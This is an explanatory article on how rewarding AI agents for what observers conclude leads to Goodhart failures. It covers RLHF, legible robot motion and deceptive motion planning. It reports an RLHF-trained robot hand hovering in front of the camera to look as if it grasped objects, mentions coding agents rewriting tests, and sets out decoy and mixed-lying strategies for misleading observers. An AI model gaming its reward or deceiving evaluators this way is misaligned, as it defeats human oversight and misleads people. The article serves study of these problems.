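# Rewarding AI agents for how observers interpret them: Goodhart effects and manipulation

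## What it means to reward an agent for what observers conclude

In reinforcement learning, an AI system called the agent tries out behavior and receives a numerical score, the reward, for each attempt. Training then makes highly rewarded behavior more frequent. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. Most of what people want from a robot or a chatbot has no such rules, so developers base the reward on the judgments of a person, or of a model that imitates human judgments. A person might watch a robot reach across a table and conclude that it is going for the cup, or read a chatbot's answer and conclude that it is correct or that the assistant was helpful. The reward depends on this conclusion, called the observer's inference.

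The agent acts, a person sees some part of what it did and forms a belief, and that belief determines the reward. Lang and Forré (2025) formalize this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Every course of action has features that the person cares about, each present to some degree. The true return, which measures how well the agent really did, is the sum of these degrees, each weighted by how much the person values the feature. The person usually can't compute this sum because they have only an observation, from which they form a belief about the degree of each feature. The apparent return is the same weighted sum, calculated from the believed degrees.

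Both sums use the same values, so a person who knows exactly what they want can still reward the wrong thing if they are mistaken about what happened. Showing them everything doesn't always help. Lang and Forré give the example of a reader who can see the whole of an attempted mathematical proof but lacks the training to tell whether it is correct.

### Two routes to a higher reward

An agent can raise the apparent return by improving the facts, or by changing what the person believes about facts that stay the same. Many actions do both. For example, a clear summary at the top of a long document helps the reader and also makes the document look better. The reward is a single number that doesn't distinguish between the two effects.

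Suppose an agent has ten hours for a task. Each hour of work raises both the true value of the result and the judge's estimate of it by 1. Each hour of presentation raises the estimate by 1.5 but doesn't change the true value.

| Hours of work | Hours of presentation | Judge's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

Each hour moved from work to presentation adds 0.5 to the estimate and takes 1 from the true value. The agent that maximizes the estimate spends all ten hours on presentation and scores 15, with a true value of 0. If every agent spent the same two hours on presentation, the judge's estimate would rank them perfectly by the work they had done. It fails because agents can choose how to divide their hours, and an hour of presentation raises the estimate more than an hour of work does.

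Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when such a trade defeats an evaluator. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only the features that the effort produces, such as test scores, and grades them by a rule under which better features never lower the grade and improvement in at least one of them always raises it. If some combination of actions takes less than one unit of effort but leaves every feature at least as high as one unit of the wanted effort would, the agent puts no effort into the wanted action under any such rule. In the ten-hour example, two thirds of an hour of presentation replaces an hour of work, so the judge can't induce the agent to work by making grades rise more steeply.

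The same theory shows that combining two measures can make honest effort the best choice even when each measure alone rewards gaming. Suppose a teacher grades a test and homework, and an hour of study adds 2 units to each. An hour of cheating adds 3 units to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework alone. If only one piece of work counted, the student would do better to cheat or copy than to study. But matching an hour of study on both takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which is more than an hour in total. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in such a case some weighting of the two marks makes pure study the best choice. If marks rise in proportion to effort, equal weights are enough, because an hour of study then earns 4 units and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3.

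The ten-hour judge could use the same method by adding a check that rises by 1 per hour of work and that presentation doesn't affect. If the check has more than half the weight of the estimate, the agent gains more from an hour of work than from an hour of presentation. But often the judge has no such check.

Wang and Huang (2026) are more pessimistic in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. (Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted.) They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which employees shift their effort toward the tasks their employer can measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality, and the agent values each missed dimension at a fraction of its real worth. That fraction shrinks as the agent's behavior is driven more by the evaluation and less by the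 developer's actual aims. They prove that, under these assumptions, the agent never puts more effort into the missed dimensions than the developer would want, and typically puts in less. They also argue that the gap widens as agents gain tools, because the number of possible interactions between tools grows quickly (ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190), while each additional check costs money.

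Their abstract calls the result a structural equilibrium and "not a correctable bug", which is a stronger claim than the mathematics supports. Their model assumes that each kind of effort improves only one dimension of quality, so it leaves out effort like studying, which can raise two marks at once. The theorem also establishes the direction of the distortion but not its size. If the evaluation has little influence on an agent, the agent will only slightly neglect the dimensions that the evaluation misses.

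### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The judge's estimate is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law, as now stated, is that a measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. How far the measure departs from the goal depends on optimization pressure, or how hard a training or selection process pushes toward high scores. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report that high proxy scores usually go along with real quality early in training, but that the pressure later drives the model toward unusual outputs, where the evaluator has little experience and its scores are a much weaker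 sign of quality.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the link between proxy and goal can fail:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors.
- Extremal: very high scores occur under conditions where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
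- Causal: the party relying on the proxy intervenes in the system, and the intervention itself breaks the relation.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, responds to the measure and breaks the relation.

Rewards that depend on an observer are open to all four kinds, though not equally. The regressional kind comes with any imperfect measurement and is fairly mild, since selecting for high scores still helps, though less than the scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone and gets many good players, but fewer than it hoped. If quality and rating error are both normally distributed with the same spread, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better.

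Causal failure occurs when raters reward a by-product of quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

Observer-based rewards are especially prone to the extremal and adversarial kinds of failure. People learn to read behavior from ordinary cases, and an optimizer has a strong incentive to move beyond them. Observers' beliefs also have many causes besides the truth. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version of adversarial failure the cobra effect, after a (possibly invented) story from colonial India in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In this version, someone gives an agent a stake in a metric, and the agent finds a cause of the metric that the designer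 had ignored or assumed was constant, and increases it. In the ten-hour example, that cause is presentation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term "adversarial" only for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy. It treats the models of 2022 as too weak to do this, but warns that later ones might not be. The cobra effect requires less capability, because it needs only an incentive and a second cause of the rewarded outcome, which trial and error can find without any plan to mislead.

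### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most important case of an observer-based reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make language models more helpful and better behaved. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to modern neural networks, testing it on Atari games and simulated robots. RLHF has three steps.

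The first is comparison, in which a person watches two clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one or marks them as equal or impossible to compare.

The second is to fit a reward model, a network that assigns behavior a numerical reward to predict which clip the person will prefer. Under the formula also used for chess ratings, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)), where r1 and r2 are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Equal totals give 50%, and a one-point lead for clip 1 gives about 73%.

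In the third step, policy training, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect as much predicted reward as possible. All three steps ran at the same time in this setup, so new behavior kept producing new comparisons.

A reward model saves human labor, since asking a person to judge every action would take far too much time. Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe the same basic method for language models. People compare pairs of written responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for straying too far from a reference model.

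The agent therefore pursues a proxy for a proxy. The reward model stands in for the person's verdict, the verdict stands in for quality, and either substitution can fail without the other. Christiano and colleagues saw the reward model fail when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A person who saw such a rally would presumably have marked it down, but the researchers were no longer collecting comparisons by then. The natural fix is to collect them throughout training.

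That repair does not help when the person is wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Random mistakes average out over hundreds of comparisons, but mistakes caused by the agent's own behavior recur whenever the behavior does, and the reward model learns them as preferences.

### The robot hand of 2017

This happened in early work on the method. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement that accompanied the research, describes a simulated robot tasked with grasping items while evaluators watched on video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object when it held nothing.

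From that camera angle, a hand around a ball and a hand in front of a ball look much the same. The evaluators believed they were seeing a grasp and preferred those clips, so the reward model learned to score such clips highly, and the agent trained on that reward learned to hover its hand in front of the ball. Hovering is presumably also easier to learn than closing fingers around an object. The agent had no information that a camera or a person existed, and its only connection to either was the reward. Whether this counts as deception depends on whether deception requires intention, and definitions differ on that.

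OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The reward rule stayed the same, but the evaluators could tell more from the video, so the robot earned less reward for positioning itself to look successful from the camera's angle.

This example is thin evidence because it is a single anecdote about a toy simulation, with no count of how often the trick occurred. It is also old, and the agent had none of the abilities of a present-day language model. It is useful as the simplest instance of the problem, with one camera, one object and one false belief. Wang, Tian and colleagues still list "camera-angle hacks" in their classification of reward hacking, next to coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check them.

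### Legibility: the same structure in robotics

Roboticists had begun to optimize observers' beliefs some years earlier, so that people sharing a workspace with a robot could tell what it was about to do. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that researchers had tended to conflate. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. The two often conflict. When a robot reaches for one of two objects on a table, the direct path is the predictable one, but it may leave the observer guessing for the first part of the reach. A path that swings out to the right is less predictable, but it shows early on that the robot is reaching for the object on the right.

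To produce legible motion, the robot's planner needs a model of what the observer will infer, and it searches for the path that scores best under that model. *Generating Legible Motion*, by Dragan and Srinivasa, describes going from measuring legibility to producing it as a step toward "I know how to make you believe I am grasping this". *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes a more recent framework that builds legibility into the reward itself. The agent maximizes a "legible reward", which is high when a single action reveals its objective.

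A big difference from RLHF is that a legibility score depends on the robot's actual goal. The score rises when the observer assigns more probability to that goal, so a robot with a fixed goal can't improve its score by convincing people of something false. In RLHF, the evaluator supplies a verdict, and the calculation doesn't compare it with the facts.

This safeguard depends on the choice of target, though, and the same methods work just as well with a dishonest one. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) points out that research on hiding an agent's plans and research on revealing them both study what an observer will conclude from the agent's behavior. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) notes that its own models of human expectations, which help a system explain itself, can also be used to obfuscate and lie. Even with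 an honest target, the planner optimizes against a model of the observer, so a path can gain points wherever that model differs from the real person.

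## How optimizing a robot's legibility score makes it less clear to people

The standard formula for the observer's inference comes from Dragan and colleagues. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the full derivation along with their experiments. The formula works reasonably well for slightly exaggerated motion. When a planner exaggerates the motion much more, the computed score keeps rising while people become less sure what the robot is doing.

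### From a path to a belief about the goal

The model assumes that people expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently, an idea known in psychology as the principle of rational action. The planner measures each path's inefficiency as a cost, C. If people expect a robot's hand to move straight to an object, C could be the length of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use squared velocity added up over the motion, which is lowest for a steady movement in a straight line. The model gives each path a probability proportional to exp(−C), so an observer regards inefficient paths as possible but unlikely. Each increase of 1 in C makes a path about 2.7 times less likely.

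Suppose the observer has seen the hand travel from its start S to a point Q and doesn't know which object it is after. For each candidate goal G, the model works out an excess cost, which is how much the robot would have wasted so far if G were its goal:

excess(G) = C(S→Q) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G)

V is the lowest possible cost of getting from one point to another. The first two terms give the cheapest trip to G that includes the observed part, and the last term subtracts the cheapest trip of all. Bayes' rule then turns the excess costs into probabilities:

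P(G | path so far) = P(G) · exp(−excess(G)) / (the sum of the same product over all candidate goals)

P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before the robot moved. If all goals seemed equally likely, the observer favors whichever goal makes the motion so far look most efficient. The formula is an approximation, so the planner doesn't have to sum over every path the robot might have taken.

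The legibility score follows the probability of the true goal through the whole motion and averages it, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A typical weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the total duration. With three checks during a reach, weighted 3, 2 and 1, a path scores 0.63 if the observer's probability for the true goal is 0.5, then 0.7, then 0.9. It scores 0.9 if the probability is 0.9 at all three checks.

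Predictability, which assumes an observer who knows the goal, depends only on how costly the whole path is:

predictability = exp(−C)

The most predictable path is therefore the most efficient one. Dragan and Srinivasa compare legibility and predictability to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when somebody else has to read the result, but a friend who opened their diary would expect their ordinary scrawl.

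The two scores agree when the efficient path to the goal would make no sense for any other goal. They also agree when the goal is the middle of three objects in a row, because a swing to either side would suggest that the robot was heading for a neighboring object. They conflict when two objects are close together, and the planner then exaggerates the motion, as animators have long done to make a character's intentions clear. This exaggeration results from maximizing the legibility score, and nobody programmed it into the robot.

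Before relying on the scores, the researchers compared them with what people infer. They recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human, each reaching for one of two nearby objects. One path scored higher on predictability and the other on legibility. To test legibility, they asked viewers to stop the video once they knew the goal. The legible paths averaged 6.75 on a measure that combined speed and accuracy, compared with 5.73 for the predictable paths and 2.5 expected from random guessing. The difference between the paths was statistically significant but small; the choice of path explained about 2% of the variation.

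The predictability score failed for HERB, whose supposedly predictable path matched people's expectations no better than its other path. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. Both scores depend on C, and for this robot C didn't describe what people expected.

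### Why the score keeps rising

The planner that Dragan and Srinivasa built starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly nudges every point on it to raise the legibility score. They proved that in some scenes this process can make the motion arbitrarily unpredictable.

This happens because, in the formula for the observer's belief, the cost of what the robot has already done, C(S→Q), is part of the excess cost for every goal, so it cancels out of the comparison between goals. The comparison then depends on how much closer the robot has come to each goal. A huge detour carries no penalty as long as it would be an even worse way to reach the other goal.

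With two goals and the squared-velocity cost, moving any point on the path in the direction from the wrong goal to the right one raises the probability of the right goal. Each further step of the same size multiplies the odds by the same factor. The gains in probability shrink as it approaches 1, but they reach zero only in the limit where the path is bent infinitely far and its cost is infinite. The planner can therefore always improve the path by bending it further, so how strange the motion gets depends on how long the planner runs.

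Obstacles can make this worse. In one of their examples, the planner moved the path much closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because passing on that side separated the two goals better. The problem also affects systems other than robot arms. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), first presented at a workshop in 2021, cites earlier work on planning in which legibility can rise without limit at the expense of plan cost.

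This is the extremal kind of Goodhart failure. The researchers had tested the observer model on modest bends, but the optimizer went on to choose paths for which they had no reason to trust the model. A real person who sees a wild detour may stop comparing the two objects and decide that the robot is broken or has a different goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is a trust region, a limit on how costly the path may become:

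maximize legibility, subject to C ≤ β

Once the path reaches the limit, β, the planner can still reshape it but can't make it any less efficient. The formula for the observer's belief doesn't give a value for β, so the researchers tested people to look for one.

### Two studies with people

The researchers expected legibility to rise with β at first and then fall. For the first study, they recruited 320 people online and kept 297 responses after discarding those that were incomplete or failed an attention check. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video of a dot moving toward one of two goals, and stopped it when they felt confident which goal the dot was heading for. Wrong answers scored 0, and right answers scored more the earlier they came. The seven versions of the video showed the direct path and the planner's best paths for β = 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320.

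The first half of the prediction held. Every path with a β of 20 or more did significantly better than the direct path, and the average peaked at β = 40. But the predicted fall didn't appear, as the average at β = 320 was not significantly lower than at 40.

The distribution of scores suggested a reason. At high values of β, people either named the goal almost immediately or waited until the dot reached it. Hardly anyone stopped the video in between, so the study provided little evidence about how clear the middle of the video was.

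The researchers therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people and three versions: the direct path, β = 40 and β = 320. This time everyone saw exactly the first half of the motion. They then guessed the goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and said how far they believed that the dot was heading for neither goal. Confidence, with confident wrong answers counting against it, was higher at 40 than at 320 or on the direct path. People in the 320 group also believed much more strongly that the dot was going for neither goal. (For the difference in confidence between 40 and 320 the paper prints p = 0.45, which would mean no effect. The test statistic beside it, t = 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom, corresponds to about 0.02 before any correction for multiple comparisons, so the printed value is presumably a misprint.)

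The expected decline appeared only in the second study, which the researchers designed after the first failed to show it. Their explanation for the first result is plausible, and a person who shares a table with a robot often has to act after seeing only the first half of a reach. But the second study tested only one value above 40, eight times as large, so it doesn't show where the decline begins. Both studies used a dot on a screen and a single pair of goals. The first study gives stronger evidence for a more modest conclusion, which is that beyond a certain point, a higher legibility score brought people no measurable benefit.

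A value of β that works in one setting may also fail in another. In the earlier experiment with three characters, legible motion helped less when the character was human. The researchers suspect that people have such firm expectations of how humans move that even slightly odd motion lowers their confidence, which would call for a smaller β. They also acknowledge that the trust region keeps the planner away from paths where the model is wrong but doesn't correct the model.

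### Letting the observer conclude "neither"

The observer in the formula must divide all of their belief between the listed goals. To see how much this matters, suppose two goals seemed equally likely at the start, and the robot can take one of three increasingly extravagant paths. The last two columns add a third hypothesis, that the robot wants neither object, with a fixed weight of e^−5 (about 0.007) however the robot moves.

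| Excess cost for true goal | Excess cost for other goal | P(true goal), two hypotheses | P(true goal), with "neither" | P("neither") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.99995 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

Adding "neither" as a third hypothesis hardly matters for the first two paths. On the third path, the two-goal observer is almost certain of the true goal, because a wasted cost of 10 is still far lower than one of 20. The three-hypothesis observer also accounts for 10 being high in itself. The true goal's weight falls from 1 to e^−10, about 0.00005, which makes "neither" more likely.

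The third row also suggests why the first study could have missed a loss of clarity. Someone who thinks "neither" is 99% likely but has to name one of the two objects will still name the right one, because it is still about 22,000 times more likely than the other. The confusion would show up only if the researchers asked about it, as they did in the follow-up.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) include this extra hypothesis in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*. Their observer has several explicit hypotheses about the agent, plus the hypothesis that none of them is correct. The model represents this last case as an agent that acts at random, so everything it might do has the same small likelihood. When the agent does something that the explicit hypotheses explain badly, the observer's belief shifts toward the last hypothesis,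 and the observer may start forming new ones.

Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of an office robot delivering coffee, watched by a manager who thinks it could be delivering either coffee or mail. If the manager can't imagine a third possibility, the most legible way for the robot to start is with a long detour that completely rules out mail. If the manager can imagine one, the detour mostly suggests that something is wrong, and a more ordinary route that still points to coffee is more legible. They conclude that behavior an observer can't explain is also illegible, and point out that earlier definitions of legibility excluded this by giving zero probability to any explanation the observer hadn't already considered.

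Adding this hypothesis means that bending the path too far lowers the score. In the calculation above, "neither" becomes as likely as the true goal at an excess cost of 5. A trust region limits the bending more crudely, by keeping the path's cost low enough that leaving out the hypothesis wouldn't matter much.

But someone still has to choose the weight, and the result depends heavily on it. With e^−10 instead of e^−5, the true goal in the last row would have a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.007. The right weight probably also varies between people and over time. Sreedharan and colleagues note that someone who knows the robot is trying to communicate may accept odd behavior more readily, and that a second strange move may surprise people less than the first. Their paper is theoretical, and they did not test any of this on people.

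### Legibility against the task in later methods

Most later methods add a weighted legibility term to the task objective. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) does this for a reinforcement learning agent that travels through tunnels, collects reward on cells of its color and must avoid obstacles. It scores each action by its expected future reward plus α times the logarithm of the probability that an observer would infer the right policy from it. The observer is a copy of the agent's network.

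With α = 0, this simulated observer gave the right policy an average probability of 0.30, and the agent completed 99% of the tunnels without a collision. With α = 1, the figures were 0.48 and 95%. Raising α to 5 added only 0.03 to the probability but cut the completion rate to 87%. In some layouts, the agent avoided the other colors so strongly that it missed its own. No people took part in this experiment, and although *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) presents the same figures and describes a user study, that study concerns robots that put their plans into words.

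*Teammates, Am I Clear?* trains a leader on the legible reward alone, while a follower, also a program, has to infer the next target from the leader's behavior. When the targets were food items that stayed in place, teams with a legible leader finished faster in five of seven grid sizes. When the targets were prey that ran away, these teams needed about 90 steps instead of 113 on the smallest grid but were no faster on the two larger ones, even though the follower on the middle grid identified the next prey sooner. The researchers suspect that the time a leader spends signaling also lets the prey regroup, and they suggest switching between legible and efficient behavior depending on the situation.

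*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) also evaluates its policies on simulated trajectories with a modeled observer. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) replace the weight with a number that the user sets between −1, for the most ambiguous motion, and 1, for the most legible. A generative model then produces a matching path. Ambiguous motion could help a robot hide its goal. A setting of 1 corresponds to the most legible path among the training examples, which Shi and colleagues drew from a bounded family of curves, so the method in effect has a built-in trust region. They measured the results only with computed legibility scores and left tests with people to future work.

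Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did test people in *Legible Shared Autonomy*. Their robot arm helps a person with a motor impairment, who steers it with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want. When two objects are close together, an efficient path toward one doesn't reveal which the robot has guessed, so the user can't tell whether it is safe to let go of the joystick. The robot therefore picks the action that maximizes progress toward the guessed object plus legibility weighted by λ.

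In a simulation with 20 participants, the researchers paused each attempt halfway and asked whether the robot had understood. The share of yes answers rose from 38% with λ = 0 to 96% with λ = 5 and 99% with λ = 10. The share who correctly named the robot's guess rose from 54% to 96% and 99%. On a ten-point scale, ratings of how intuitive the robot seemed kept rising, from 3.9 to 6.7 to 8.35, but ratings of the collaboration rose from 4.25 to 7.0 and then leveled off at 6.95. Some participants found the robot too assertive at the highest setting.

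Too much legibility here made people feel worse about working with the robot, but it never reduced clarity. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues only let the planner choose among directions in a cone around the direct one, which rules out large detours. With a real arm and 15 participants, legible motion reduced the effort people put into the joystick by 27% but made the task take 12% longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that designers should tune legibility to the task rather than maximize it. They didn't examine what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, but they warn that its mistaken belief could then become harder for the user to ignore.

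A legible path can also fail without being strange. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway two meters wide while a robot came toward them. The study compared five controllers. One had no legibility term, and one made the robot's destination clear, as in the original formula. The other three signaled which side the robot would pass on, and two of these adapted the side to the person's movements. The study also measured how many seconds before their closest approach the person and the robot had settled on a comfortable gap.

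| What the robot signals | Rated competence (1–9) | Gap settled, seconds before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, adaptive (Social Momentum) | 5.75 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Passing side, adaptive (artificial side goals) | 5.66 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Passing side, chosen at random | 5.05 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 | 9% |

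Signaling the destination gave no better results than signaling nothing, and the robot did even less to get out of the way. Both possible destinations lay at the ends of the hallway, so the most legible path was also the most efficient, straight down the middle. Participants complained that the robot "took the same path I was moving". Limiting how inefficient the path could be would have changed nothing, because pedestrians want to know which side to take, and the score measured how clearly the robot showed its destination, which they either already knew or didn't need to know.

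The adaptive controllers both signaled to people and accommodated them, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The controller that picked a side at random helps separate them, since it signaled without accommodating. People settled the encounter almost a second earlier with it than with no signal, but rated the robot no more competent. Competence ratings rose only with adaptation. When Goyal and colleagues asked whether people could quickly tell where the robot was heading, answers didn't differ significantly between any of the five controllers.

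In a second study, another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Their ratings no longer distinguished the adaptive controllers from the one without a signal, but the motion tracking still did. With no signal, people and the robot settled on a comfortable gap 0.81 seconds before their closest approach, compared with 2.35 seconds under Social Momentum.

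## When shaping an observer's beliefs becomes deception or manipulation

The planners described so far try to give people a true belief about the robot. It takes very little new mathematics to build one that misleads them. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, kept the formula for the observer's inference and changed the objective, so that the robot looks for the path that makes its actual goal seem least likely:

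minimize ∫ P(actual goal | path up to t) dt

When there are only two candidate goals, making the true goal seem as unlikely as possible also makes the wrong one seem as likely as possible, because their probabilities add up to 1. A robot whose goal is the left bottle starts with what looks like a legible reach for the right one, then turns left at the end.

To see how people would go about it, the researchers asked six volunteers and a professional animator to draw misleading paths for a dot. They then wrote an objective for each of the main strategies:

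- Exaggerating: maximize the probability of a decoy goal along the whole path. About two thirds of the volunteers' paths did this.
- Switching: make the decoy look likely for the first quarter of the motion, the actual goal for the second, and so on (14% of paths).
- Staying ambiguous: keep the two likeliest goals as close to equally probable as possible, which sends the robot up the middle until it has to commit (about 5%).

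According to the model, exaggerating should work best because it makes the observer confidently mistake a decoy for the real goal during most of the path. An ambiguous path only leaves the observer undecided, and a switching path partly reveals the real goal.

### How people reacted

To test this prediction, the researchers showed 313 people a video of the dot, stopped the video at one of six points, and asked which goal the dot was heading for. Exaggerating fooled the most people, followed by ambiguity and then switching. The ambiguous path fooled people better than the model predicted. It ran straight up the middle, yet a surprising number of viewers were sure the dot was "clearly" going to one side.

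The decoy strategy also worked with a real robot arm in a test with 120 people. Those it fooled reasoned much as the observer model assumes. One wrote that the first part of the movement would have been "an inefficient motion if the robot were reaching for the other bottle". People can read legible motion because they expect the robot to move efficiently, and the decoy exploits the same expectation.

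Twelve people then played a game against the arm. The robot reached for one of two bottles, and the player had to grab that bottle first. After two practice rounds with direct motion, the robot made a decoy reach. Players rated it a better adversary afterwards and trusted it less, and both changes were statistically significant. But only 7 of the 12 thought the robot had misled them on purpose. Of the rest, three thought the arm had to move that way, and two thought a programmer had scripted the motion.

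One player who saw the trick as deliberate trusted the robot as much as before, because it had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had played fair but trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them. Every player faced the same trick, so the study can't separate the effect of being deceived from the effect of doing badly in a round.

Repetition changed which strategy worked. In the last study, 51 people watched six reaches, guessed the goal halfway through each one, and then saw how it ended. In the first round, the decoy fooled everyone and the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, people had begun to distrust the decoy, and ambiguity fooled significantly more of them.

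The most successful strategy over all six rounds mixed decoys with honest, legible reaches. The researchers derived it from a game in which the robot chooses whether to lie and the person chooses whether to believe it. The robot's best plan is to lie half the time, at random. The honest reaches apparently kept people believing the robot, so later decoys still worked. The evidence is weak, with only about 17 people per strategy, and the researchers expect the advantage to fade to chance over many more rounds.

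When there are only two candidate goals, a robot that always uses a decoy reveals its real goal to anyone who knows its habit. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a stricter standard, under which a planner is secure only if its visible behavior would be the same whichever candidate goal was real.

Misleading behavior can also make observers suspicious before they work out the agent's goal. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues showed 30 people videos of agents that might be heading for something dangerous. Viewers found planned deception and obfuscation more suspicious than efficient behavior, though not obviously hostile. The decoy planner can't anticipate this reaction because the observer in its formula has to pick one of the listed goals.

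### Clear to allies, unclear to adversaries

Sometimes a robot should inform one observer and mislead another, as a soccer player does when feinting past an opponent while signaling to a teammate. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) describes how to do this by exploiting differences in what observers can perceive. In its example, factories A and B each hold two packages, and a truck collects two of the four. An ally can tell which factory a package came from, but an adversary can't tell the packages apart. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the ally can only narrow the choice to four possible pairs. If it takes both from A, the ally knows exactly which two it took, while the adversary still faces all six possible pairs.

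Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, extended the idea to motion planning. Each observer sees only part of the area and has a "motive" between −1 for an adversary and 1 for an ally. The path should be legible to allies and illegible to adversaries. Because they define illegibility as 1 minus legibility, the whole problem reduces, apart from a constant, to

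maximize the sum over all observers of motive × legibility

When an adversary is present, the planner has the agent either head for a decoy while in view or stay out of sight. The table shows the computed legibility of the true goal to one ally and one adversary.

| What the observers can see | Path | Ally | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly different areas | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Partly different areas | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
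| Partly different areas | Out of adversary's sight | 0.540 | 0 |
| Ally's area lies inside that of a weak adversary (−0.25) | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| Ally's area lies inside that of a weak adversary (−0.25) | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Adversary's area lies inside that of a weak ally (0.25) | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| Adversary's area lies inside that of a weak ally (0.25) | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

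The robot can inform its ally and mislead its adversary when the two see different stretches of the path, but when one observer's view contains the other's, the decoy misleads the ally about as much as the adversary. The score of 0 for staying out of sight is a convention, since an adversary who sees nothing can still guess. All the observers were formulas, not people. The planner's paths also became more extreme the longer it ran, a problem familiar from legible motion.

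The sign of one term in this objective determines whether the robot informs or misleads an observer. The observer model and search procedure stay the same, so the robot's honesty depends on whether the belief it is rewarded for producing is true.

### Intentional deception

A legible reach looks innocent and a decoy reach looks deceptive because only the legible one is meant to give observers a true belief, but other cases are harder. Suppose a user asks a chatbot trained on user ratings whether a business plan is sound, and the chatbot calls the plan excellent when it is seriously flawed. Whether this answer is deceptive, manipulative or just wrong depends on how deception and manipulation are defined, and *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) notes a significant lack of agreement about what either word means.

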